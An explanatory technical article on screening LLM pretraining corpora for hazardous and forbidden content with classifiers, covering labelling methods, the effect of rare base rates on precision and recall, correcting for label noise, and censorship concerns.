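# Screening pretraining corpora with classifiers: costs, errors and how to check the result

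## What screening a pretraining corpus involves

Pretraining is the first stage of making a large language model, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This text, called the pretraining corpus, usually contains billions of documents, mostly from the web. The developer wants to keep some of them out, for example because they explain how to make a weapon or contain someone's medical records. Screening means finding and removing those documents before training begins. Automatic classifiers do nearly all of this work because the corpus is too large for people to read. Screening costs money, and it misses some unwanted documents and removes others that should stay. The result is also hard to check because unwanted documents are so rare.

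### Documents, tokens and scale

A document is one unit of the corpus, such as a web page, a scientific paper or a file of source code. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer OpenAI used for its gpt-oss models has a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. Vocabularies differ between developers, so a token count should be reported with the name of the tokenizer.

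For its most recent large training run, the open-source project Marin started with 152 open datasets. Together they held 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, counted with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, according to Held's *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026). The average document was about 1,350 tokens long. Looking at each document for one second would take almost 600 years. Marin's collection is not unusually large. Held puts the training data of recent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, at 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Reflection AI began with 245 billion raw web pages for its Beam model and still had 97 billion documents after removing exact copies, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

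Removing duplicates before screening leaves fewer documents to score. Marin's deduplication removed 2.33 billion. Some documents are then repeated during training. Reflection AI had 13.7 trillion unique tokens but trained on 23.8 trillion, because it used the sources it valued most more than once, with an average of 2.3 passes over code and 2.1 over science and mathematics. If the screen misses a hazardous paper in one of those categories, the model will probably see it more than once.

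Besides screening, developers drop low-quality pages and "decontaminate" the corpus by deleting the answers to benchmark tests. Marin does this by looking for exact matches of 13 words in a row, which is possible because the developer has a copy of the text to look for. But nobody has a complete list of the pages that would help someone build a weapon, so a screen for hazardous knowledge has to detect documents that its builders have never seen.

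### Why remove text before training

The alternative to screening is to leave the corpus alone and deal with the problem afterwards. Developers routinely train models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that block suspicious prompts. But the knowledge stays in the model, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a refusal. The problem is worse with open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights after people have downloaded them, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on data they choose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can often undo post-training protections cheaply. Fine-tuning can even undo them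 by accident, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the non-profit research group's 2025 filtering experiments.

Another option is to remove the knowledge after training, but existing "unlearning" methods struggle to do so completely without damaging other abilities, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a report on experiments at Anthropic. This makes it appealing never to teach the model the knowledge. EleutherAI gives the example of a would-be bomber, who would get little help from a model that had never learned about bomb-making, even if it answered every request.

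A filtered model can still use information that a user pastes into the prompt or that a search tool fetches, and someone who has the missing documents can train the model on them. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using protein sequence models trained without viral proteins. Recovering the lost performance cost about 80 dollars of computing time, even for the largest model. Protein models are far smaller than frontier language models, so this figure does not apply directly to them, but the result suggests that screening works worst against people who already have the removed material.

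Refusals do not help with material that the developer is not allowed to use at all. If a licence forbids training on a book, training on it breaches the licence, and a later refusal to quote the book does not undo the breach.

### What developers try to remove

Hazardous knowledge is text that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Much of it is legal, and a good deal is dual-use. For example, a paper on how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine laboratory and someone making a weapon. Forbidden material is anything that law, a licence or the developer's own policy rules out, regardless of how a reader might use it. It includes illegal images, personal data, credentials such as leaked passwords, and works the developer has no licence to use.

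The two families need somewhat different tools. Forbidden material often comes from recognisable sources. OpenAI (2025), describing its privacy practices, reports excluding known sources of illegal content and sites that mainly aggregate personal data before any finer filtering. A licence can also determine whether a whole dataset is usable. Marin accepts only data whose creators license it permissively or explicitly allow model training. Hazardous knowledge can appear in a journal, a forum thread or a scanned manual, so the developer has to judge each document by its content.

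Screening is now ordinary practice. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists safety filtering among the steps before training. For illegal content, OpenAI says only that its measures "may include" keyword rules, model-based classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. OpenAI also reported filtering the pretraining data for its 2025 gpt-oss models for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Reflection AI filtered harmful content and personal information out of Beam's pretraining data. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI instead removed security-related text from the training stages after pretraining. Although these statements are good evidence that developers screen their data, they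 give little indication of how well the screening works. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that model providers who reported filtering for safety described neither their methods nor the amount they removed, and OpenAI's 2026 summary gives no amounts either.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, usually after learning from labelled examples. To screen a corpus, it gives each document a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for documents that look more like the target content. The developer picks a threshold, removes every document that scores at or above it, and trains the model on the rest. Chen and colleagues screened for CBRN text this way, with a threshold of 0.939. That threshold is meaningful only for their classifier, since another one could give the same documents quite different scores.

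Lowering the classifier's threshold removes more of the target documents but also more harmless ones, and raising it keeps more of both. Real classifiers don't separate the two groups perfectly, so any threshold misses some target documents or removes some harmless ones.

Classifiers range from simple word lists to large language models. Chen and colleagues tried both, matching documents against a list of names connected with CBRN harm and prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading language model, to judge each document against written rules. A developer can also combine two classifiers in a staged filter, running one that needs little compute on every document and one that needs more on whatever the first flags. Filters can also remove parts of documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens and found that this weakened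 the unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents, but did less harm to the model's other abilities.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Each document is either a target document, which the screen should remove, or a clean one, and the screen either removes it or keeps it, so there are four possible outcomes. The example here is an invented corpus of 10 billion documents and 10 trillion tokens, in which one document in every 10,000, or one million in total, is a target. The screen in the table, also invented, catches 80% of the target documents and wrongly removes one clean document in 1,000.

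| | Screen removes it | Screen keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Target document | True positive: 800,000 | False negative (a miss): 200,000 |
| Clean document | False positive: 9,999,000 | True negative: 9,989,001,000 |

Five rates follow from the four counts.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Target documents as a share of the corpus before screening | 1,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.01% |
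| Recall | Share of target documents that the screen removes | 800,000 / 1,000,000 = 80% |
| Precision | Share of removed documents that are target documents | 800,000 / 10,799,000 = 7.4% |
| False positive rate | Share of clean documents that the screen removes | 9,999,000 / 9,999,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Residual rate | Target documents as a share of the corpus after screening | 200,000 / 9,989,201,000 = 0.002% |

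Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. Both depend on how many clean documents the screen wrongly removes. The false positive rate is the share of all clean documents in the corpus that the screen removes, while precision is the share of removed documents that it was right to remove. Each wrong removal therefore raises the false positive rate and lowers precision. A developer could truthfully say that this screen keeps 99.9% of clean documents, even though more than nine in ten of its removals are mistakes.

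Accuracy, the share of all documents that the screen classifies correctly, is close to useless here because a screen that removed nothing would score 99.99%.

The residual rate describes the text the model actually trains on. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

residual rate = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

When *b* and *f* are both small, the denominator is close to 1 and the residual rate is roughly *b*(1 − *r*). In the example, that is 0.01% × 0.2 = 0.002%, or about one target document in 50,000. So for any small base rate, a recall of 80% cuts the concentration of target documents to about a fifth, as long as the screen removes little clean text.

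In practice, a developer doesn't know the four cells, only the two totals, here 10,799,000 documents removed and 9,989,201,000 kept. To estimate how many documents in each total were classified correctly, the developer has people or a more careful classifier label a sample. A few hundred labels from the removed documents give a fair estimate of precision. Misses are much harder to estimate, because a reader would have to go through about 50,000 kept documents, on average, to find one. Chen and colleagues read samples of the text their classifier had flagged and found that it matched what they meant to remove. This suggests that precision was good, but it doesn't measure how much the classifier missed.

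### What a screen has to answer for

Anyone who runs or evaluates a screen needs to know how much unwanted text it misses, how much clean text it discards and what it costs.

The 200,000 target documents that the classifier misses in the example contain about 200 million tokens, if they are of average length. Whether that is a lot depends on what a model can learn from them.

The discarded clean text comes to about 10 billion tokens, only a thousandth of the corpus, but the clean documents that classifiers wrongly remove tend to be close to the target topic. Chen and colleagues saw the main damage from overly aggressive CBRN filtering in ordinary chemistry and biology. Cruder methods discard far more clean text. EleutherAI's experiments used a blocklist of about 6,000 terms that triggered removal or further review. When used alone, the blocklist caught roughly a tenth of the training data,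 which would be a trillion tokens in the example corpus.

Compute limits how far a developer can reduce screening errors. Moving the classifier's threshold only trades missed documents for wrongly removed ones, or the reverse. Reducing both takes a better classifier, which usually means a bigger one. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on labelled examples, but running it over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Anthropic used a much smaller model. Developers measure the compute for both screening and training in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. EleutherAI screened more than 400 million documents while adding less than 1% to the FLOPs of training, using a staged filter that sent only the documents flagged by its blocklist to a neural classifier.

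## Defining the target and labelling examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples what to remove, so someone first has to write a rule for what counts as a target and apply it to thousands of documents. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later because developers usually test the classifier on the same kind of labels they trained it on.

### Turning "hazardous" into a rule

The easiest rules use facts that are already recorded. For example, developers of biological sequence models can filter by organism. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data of Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). This rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular genome is dangerous, but it also removes harmless viruses.

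Web text carries no such record. Reflection AI screened Beam's corpus for sexual content but has put off building detectors for individual harms.

For hazardous knowledge, researchers have mostly based their definition of the target on a test. EleutherAI used WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, and counted a document as a target if it contained that sort of knowledge. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a safe stand-in for a hazardous subject and took their definition from the topics in three medical exams. Their list includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, and excludes psychiatry, public health, epidemiology and childcare. A list like this settles many cases quickly, but the line is somewhat arbitrary, and many papers cover both an included topic, such as virology, and an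 excluded one, such as epidemiology.

Borrowing the definition from a test lets the developer later use that test to check whether the model lacks the knowledge. It also postpones deciding exactly what content is acceptable. EleutherAI acknowledges that a real deployment needs a precise boundary between acceptable and unacceptable content, and that its experiments didn't try to draw one.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that the boundary is hard to draw in dual-use science because hazardous and benign work share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. Keywords therefore can't separate them. Another difficulty is that a rule about documents describes the knowledge in them, while the developer cares about what the model can do. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge. Their rule would leave that text in even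 if it were applied perfectly.

One way to ease the problem is to separate a very small set of topics with catastrophic potential from a wider set of dual-use research, as *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing refusals, does. Developers would exclude the first set from training data and keep the second for access-controlled models that legitimate scientists can use. The rule for deletion can then be narrow because borderline research has another safeguard. This approach requires a second model, although Rathi and Radford think a developer could make one fairly efficiently by further training a filtered model on the missing material.

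Labelling rules for harmful web pages have to separate pages that discuss a harm from pages that promote it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sort pages into safe, topical and toxic. They keep a page on suicide prevention as topical and remove one that romanticises suicide as toxic. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) use a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the labeller gives each text the highest score that applies. A developer using this scale still has to choose which scores count as targets.

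Any such rule also needs a default for borderline documents. EleutherAI instructed its automatic labeller to mark them as targets, and to lean towards doing the same for technical text about COVID.

### Labels from scientific papers

WMDP had already collected 24,453 papers containing target knowledge and 66,360 on general biology, all from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The target papers include those used to write the test questions. To keep target knowledge out of the general set, WMDP excluded papers that matched keywords from the target topics. This probably also removed many borderline biology papers, which a classifier needs to see to learn what to keep.

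EleutherAI's main worry was that nearly all the examples were papers, while the same knowledge can appear in a lecture transcript, a news story or an exam. It tried three remedies. First, it used a Llama model to rewrite each target paper, and a sample of the general papers, as a lecture, an exam and an article. It kept all versions of a paper together in either the training or the test data, so the classifier was never tested on rewrites of papers it had trained on. Second, it added texts on other subjects, such as law, physics and hacking, as clean examples. Third, it had Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, label about 75,000 web documents that its blocklist had flagged. The model labelled roughly one in nine of them as targets.

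The resulting training set had 198,184 documents.

| Source of the example | Target | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewrites by a Llama model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

Less than a tenth of the target examples came from the web, although the pretraining corpus was web text. Two thirds were rewrites. The prompts for the lectures and articles required the model to keep all the technical terms and data, so these documents have the content of a paper in a different style. They differ from forum threads in which people half-remember a method and correct each other, and the training set may contain very few such threads.

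EleutherAI didn't measure its filters' accuracy on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. It read a few of the documents the classifier had removed, including a page about a basketball tournament cut short by COVID, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and some French translation exercises. EleutherAI suspects that the classifier misclassified the French text because all its training examples were in English. A handful of documents is too few to estimate an error rate, but these are the mistakes one would expect from a classifier trained mostly on English scientific papers.

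### Synthetic documents

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to compare their classifiers on, so they generated some. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, as the harmless examples. For the harmful ones, they had a version of the same model without refusal training answer questions from WMDP.

Having a model write the example documents is quick, needs no experts and can produce as many examples as the developer wants. But the documents are all answers to exam questions, which few web pages resemble. The best-scoring classifier was also built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so much the same model wrote and judged the documents, which may have inflated its score.

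The classifier did worse on real text. When Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on the pretraining corpus, the filtering did not reduce the trained model's CBRN knowledge. They suggest that real documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, or that harm may be too subtle to capture in a written prompt, so that a classifier has to learn it from examples. The first explanation would call for better test documents and the second for a different kind of classifier, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

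### Labelling single tokens with a sparse autoencoder

Rathi and Radford wanted to filter individual tokens, so they needed a label for each one. Such fine-grained labels are hard to obtain, so they extracted them from the internals of another language model.

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild this list from a few components at a time, chosen from a large set called latents. Because so few can be active at once, each latent tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content, such as references to health. Another model can describe this content in words, based on the text that activates the latent. Rathi and Radford used a public autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, made for Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

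1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each latent, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After Rathi and Radford discarded latents whose descriptions fitted poorly, 600 remained.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these latents responded to it very strongly, at least four standard deviations above the average. Requiring two guards against latents that respond to anything vaguely biological.
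3. They then looked at the neighbours of each medical token and labelled them medical too if at least one of the latents responded at all. They repeated this until no more labels changed. In the phrase "insert the catheter", this step is meant to catch all three words and not only the last.

Running a model of that size over a whole pretraining corpus would cost far too much. So Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic, and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens from it. Training a small model on a large model's judgments is called distillation. The small classifier is built on a model with 224 million parameters and uses the text on both sides of a token, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

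The labels are noisy. Rathi and Radford chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results, and their printed samples contain mistakes. The method also needs an autoencoder that has latents for the subject. Medicine is a large and common subject, but they warn that autoencoders for small models may lack suitable latents in more realistic and difficult domains. For those cases they tested a simpler method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 labels a whole sentence or document and every token gets that label. The resulting classifiers were only slightly worse.

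In another experiment, Rathi and Radford had a weak classifier label text and then trained a stronger one on its labels. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when the labels were for tokens, but did worse than it when they were for whole documents. A developer who screens whole documents therefore shouldn't count on training to correct the labeller's mistakes.

### Language models and people as labellers

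Mendu and colleagues began with a million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They gave GPT-4o a deliberately broad prompt, which cut the million to about 50,000 candidates, and chose 491 pages for two experts to label independently. Each expert had over five years of experience with this kind of content. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good for a task like this, but the experts still disagreed about some pages. They discussed those pages and tightened the guidelines.

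Mendu and colleagues then tuned a second prompt to bring GPT-4o's labels closer to the experts'. With this prompt, GPT-4o had 87% precision and 79% recall on toxic pages. Google's Gemini 2 Flash, given the same prompt, found only 55% of the toxic pages, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B found only 23%. So a written definition that works with one model may fail with another, and a developer who changes the labelling model has to measure the new model's errors.

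GPT-4o had trouble with news pages that reported hateful statements without endorsing them. HarmFormer, a small classifier meant for screening at scale, was trained on GPT-4o's labels, and most of its false alarms were on the same kind of page. Mendu and colleagues tested HarmFormer mainly on pages that GPT-4o had labelled, so those scores measure its agreement with GPT-4o, which missed about a fifth of the pages the experts called toxic.

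Maini and colleagues also trained their classifier on labels from a GPT-4-class model. The smaller Llama models they tried as labellers often gave scores of 4 or 5 to pages that both people and GPT-4o-mini scored 0. One such page described a student's project for motorised sunglasses and jokingly called the sun a glowing ball that sends out radiation. Llama 3.1 8B scored it 4 for suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure.

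People can check the labels, but they should do so without seeing the model's answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, reports that its labelling form showed the model's answer, which makes labellers more likely to agree with it.

### What label errors do to measured accuracy

A test set of 10,000 documents might contain 1,000 true targets. If the labeller recognises 90% of the targets (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the clean documents (its specificity), it will label 1,350 documents as targets, of which 900 are true targets and 450 are clean.

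A perfect classifier would flag the 1,000 real targets and nothing else. Only 900 of those carry a target label, so its precision measured against these labels would be 90%. Its measured recall would be 900 out of 1,350, or 67%. A second classifier that copies the labeller, mistakes included, would score 100% on both measures, although its true precision would be only 67%.

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for a similar problem in medicine, estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation for labels made by language models. Let *t* be the true share of targets, *s* the labeller's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The share of documents labelled as targets, *p*, is made up of correctly labelled targets and wrongly labelled clean documents:

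*p* = *s* × *t* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

In the test set, *p* is 13.5%, so *t* = (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%, which is correct.

The formula corrects a share rather than individual labels, but a developer can still use it to correct recall by applying it separately to the documents the classifier flags and those it passes. The perfect classifier flags 1,000 documents, of which 90% are labelled as targets, and the formula corrects this share to 100%. Of the 9,000 documents it passes, 5% are labelled as targets, and the formula corrects this share to zero. The corrected recall is therefore 100%.

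This works only if the labeller is equally reliable on both groups. For the classifier that copies the labeller, the formula gives an impossible result: 112% of the flagged documents are targets. The classifier and the labeller make the same mistakes, so comparing the classifier's output with the labels doesn't reveal them. Much the same problem arises when a classifier is trained on a model's labels and tested on more labels from that model.

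To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the developer needs a calibration set, a group of documents with trusted human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes a method for allocating these labels to reduce the uncertainty in the final estimate. With too few labels, the correction can fail badly. In the recommendation study, one dataset had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. The estimate also becomes unstable when the labeller is so poor that *s* + *c* is barely above 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains.

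Correcting for the labeller's errors is harder still when targets are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, with a specificity of 96.8%. If GPT-5.4 called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula would give a negative estimate, so the study set such estimates to zero. In the example corpus, only 0.01% of documents are targets, but a labeller with 95% specificity would mark about 5% of documents, and the correction has to subtract nearly all of that 5%. If the developer estimated the specificity at 95.1%, the corrected share would be about 0.13%, thirteen times too high. The correction is therefore useful for test sets and flagged documents, where targets are fairly common, but close to useless on a random sample of an unscreened corpus.

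### The censorship objection

Choosing a target also means deciding what a model's users won't be able to learn from it. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods for making models safe work equally well for censorship, because they can be used to enforce anyone's values. A censor can remove a historical event from a corpus with keyword filters, or a point of view with classifiers. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter their training data and keep keyword lists of material that violates "core socialist values". Researchers have also found that Western models give censored answers in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the state's influence on the Chinese text available for training.

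Political judgments can enter a safety project even when nobody intends to censor. The scoring prompt of Maini and colleagues contains a worked example in which someone calls for overthrowing the government because it is corrupt. The example scores 4 out of 5 for "illegal activity", a level at which, according to the prompt, text should be restricted or removed from public platforms. This is uncomfortably close to an offence on the Chinese lists, inciting the subversion of state power. Maini and colleagues rewrite a good deal of unsafe text with added context instead of simply deleting it, but someone still had to decide that this opinion was unsafe.

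Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop, but they count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including free expression and access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at users' expense. A narrow screen for weapons knowledge should pass that test fairly easily. A screen for "ideological harm", one of Mendu and colleagues' five categories, is harder to defend, even though their rule keeps neutral discussion of the same subjects.

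Another reply is that censors have easier tools than filtering a pretraining corpus, which takes enormous computing power and a lot of expertise. They can ban a model, block its answers or give it hidden instructions. This is only partly reassuring, because governments and large companies have the resources to filter. Filtering is also the most thorough method, since jailbreaks can't retrieve information the model never learned.

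Ball and Hackemann also call for developers to disclose their policies and data, at least to independent auditors. They admit that this does little when the state is the censor. When a screen targets hazardous knowledge, a detailed description of the target may also help the people the screen is meant to stop. EleutherAI blanked out the target categories in its published labelling prompt and withheld the documents it had removed. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking that the categories cover only what EleutherAI says they do. An auditor given the full definition in confidence could check this.

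## Precision and recall when the target is rare

Even with perfect labels, a classifier that seldom errs can remove almost only clean documents if target documents are much rarer than the clean ones it flags by mistake.

### Precision and the base rate

Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, as before. Targets make up a share *b* of the corpus and the screen removes a share *r* of them, so correct removals come to *br* of the corpus. Clean documents make up 1 − *b* and the screen removes a share *f* of those, which adds (1 − *b*)*f*. Dividing the correct removals by all removals gives

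precision = *br* / [*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

In the example corpus *b* is 0.01%. The table shows what a screen with 95% recall does there at three false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Targets removed | Clean documents removed | Precision | Share of corpus removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950,000 | 99,990,000 | 0.94% | 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 950,000 | 9,999,000 | 8.7% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 950,000 | 999,900 | 49% | 0.02% |

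In every row, 50,000 target documents stay in the corpus, or about one in every 200,000 documents kept. The model therefore trains on almost the same concentration of target material in each row, even though precision varies fiftyfold.

Precision here depends almost entirely on the base rate *b* and the false positive rate *f*. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision in the top row only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the removals to be correct, *f* has to be about as small as *b*.

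Real screens often resemble the top row. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored a large web corpus with one of Maini and colleagues' safety classifiers, which gave about 1% of the documents the highest score, "severe". Claude Opus 4.6 then rescored 975 of these and rated only 2.7% "severe" and 61% benign. Typical mistakes were domain-registration records, spam written for search engines, chemical safety data sheets and source code. If those 975 were representative, the classifier wrongly labelled just under 1% of all documents "severe", which is a respectable false positive rate, but nearly all of its "severe" labels were wrong.

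The same thing happens outside AI safety. *DEMUN* (2026), a project to find sheet music in library scans, ran a quick filter over 4 million pages. The filter flagged about 100,000, of which about 1,500 contained music, so its precision was 1.5% and its false positive rate was about 2.5%. Neither project could measure how much its filter missed, because both checked only what the filter flagged.

### Why low precision can be acceptable

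Suppose 10 million people took a medical test with the error rates in the top row, and 1,000 of them were ill. The test would correctly flag 950 of the ill people and wrongly flag about 100,000 healthy people, who would then face further tests and perhaps unnecessary treatment. A police method that accused a hundred innocent people for every culprit would be even worse. In both cases every mistake affects a particular person, so a precision below 1% is a good reason not to act on the result alone.

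The harm that mistaken removals do to a model depends on how much useful text they take out of its training set. In the top row, 99% of the removals are mistakes, but they take out only 1% of the corpus, or about 100 billion of its 10 trillion tokens. Many developers would accept that loss to remove 95% of the targets.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI shapes a model's behaviour, used a keyword filter that deliberately gave up precision for recall and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with others drawn at random from the rest, and the filtered models did about as well as the others on capability benchmarks. They still thought the filter was probably too blunt for a production model.

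The main things to measure are therefore the share of clean text lost and the topics it covers. False positives cluster around the target topic, so a false positive rate of 1% is enough to delete every document in a field that makes up 1% of the corpus.

Precision matters again when somebody has to act on each flagged document. In the top row, the classifier flags about 101 million documents. Reading them all before deletion, at one minute each, would occupy more than 800 full-time workers for a year.

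### Why precision on a test set does not transfer

Developers usually report precision on a labelled test set, where targets make up a far larger share of the documents than in any real corpus. EleutherAI tested its blocklist on 10,809 target documents and 19,521 others, so more than a third of the test set was target material. The blocklist had 98.21% recall and 44.02% precision.

Those two figures are enough to recover the false positive rate:

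1. The blocklist caught 98.21% of 10,809 targets, or about 10,616.
2. These were 44.02% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 24,100 documents.
3. The remaining 13,500 or so were clean, which is 69% of the 19,521 clean documents.

A filter that removed 69% of clean web text would be useless, but the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of documents in the actual pretraining corpus, so its false positive rate there can't have been higher than that.

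The gap comes from the choice of clean documents. Most of those in the test set were biology papers or rewrites of them, which share a lot of vocabulary with the targets. Another 6,637 were web documents that EleutherAI had taken from a pool the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist was bound to get all of them wrong. They account for about half its false positives. EleutherAI also reports that the same blocklist has a precision of 58.28% when the web documents are excluded.

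Hard examples like these are useful for training and comparing classifiers, but they don't resemble the corpus. An ordinary corpus is full of recipes, match reports and product pages, which almost never contain two terms from a list of virology vocabulary.

Precision on the real corpus was probably lower than in either test, because targets were much rarer. Llama 3.3 70B found that one in nine flagged web documents was a target. If that share was representative, the blocklist's precision on web text was about 11%, a quarter of the main test figure, and nearly 1% of the corpus was target material. That is about 90 times the base rate in the example corpus. At the example's base rate, with the same 8.42% flagged, precision would be about 0.12%.

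The effect of the base rate is easy to correct for. Rearranging the precision formula gives

precision / (1 − precision) = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × (*r* / *f*).

The left side is the odds that a removed document is a target. A new base rate changes only the first factor on the right. If a classifier has 90% precision on a test set that is half targets, those odds are 9 to 1. In the example corpus they fall to 9 to 9,999, a precision of 0.09%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends measuring recall and the false positive rate on the test set, then calculating precision for any base rate of interest.

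This correction assumes that the clean test documents resemble the clean documents in the corpus, but EleutherAI's test documents did not. The test set also has to be large. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, 19,521 clean documents would produce about two false positives on average, far too few for a reliable estimate.

The developer can estimate the false positive rate without labeling anything by running the screen on a large random sample of the corpus and measuring the fraction it flags. When targets are very rare, almost everything in the sample is clean, so if the screen flags 1% of it, the false positive rate is about 1%.

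Unlike precision, recall doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does depend on whether the targets in the test set resemble those in the corpus. EleutherAI's test set included 1,027 web documents labelled as targets, all from the pool the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist was therefore certain to catch them, so the measured recall of 98.21% doesn't show how many web pages it would miss. The test only measured recall on scientific papers and rewrites of papers, where it was 98.02%. EleutherAI concluded that its blocklist was probably catching the vast majority of target documents. That may well be true, but this test can't show it for web text.

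### F1 and rare targets

Researchers often combine precision *p* and recall *r* in a single number called F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Here TP is the number of targets removed, FP the number of clean documents removed and FN the number of targets missed. FP and FN have equal weight in the denominator, so removing a harmless recipe counts as much as missing instructions for a weapon.

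A broad screen might have 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a narrow one 50% recall and a false positive rate of 0.001%. In the example corpus, the broad screen would miss 50,000 targets and the narrow one 500,000. The narrow screen would still have the higher F1, 0.63 compared with 0.16, because it would remove about 100,000 clean documents while the broad screen would remove about 10 million. A developer who chose by F1 would therefore leave ten times as many targets in the corpus to avoid losing 0.1% of its documents.

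Choosing a threshold by F1 also makes the decision to keep or remove a document depend on the other documents in its batch. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the F1 it achieves. In their example, an item with a 10% chance of being a target counts as positive if it is the likeliest item in its batch. The same item, though no less dangerous, counts as negative in a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, because the best F1 is then about two thirds and the threshold about one third.

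Lipton and colleagues also looked at a useless classifier, one that gives every item the same score. It gets its highest F1 by marking everything as positive, which in a screen would mean deleting the whole corpus.

### ROC and precision-recall curves

F1 measures a classifier's performance at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen target document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

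Neither axis of a ROC curve depends on the base rate, which makes the curves useful for comparing classifiers but hides how many clean documents each one removes. All three screens in the table at the start of this section lie in the leftmost hundredth of the plot, where they are hard to tell apart, though one removes a hundred times as many clean documents as another. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015), on predicting new connections in networks, warns that a classifier with an area under the curve of 0.99 can still have very low precision when the network has millions of members.

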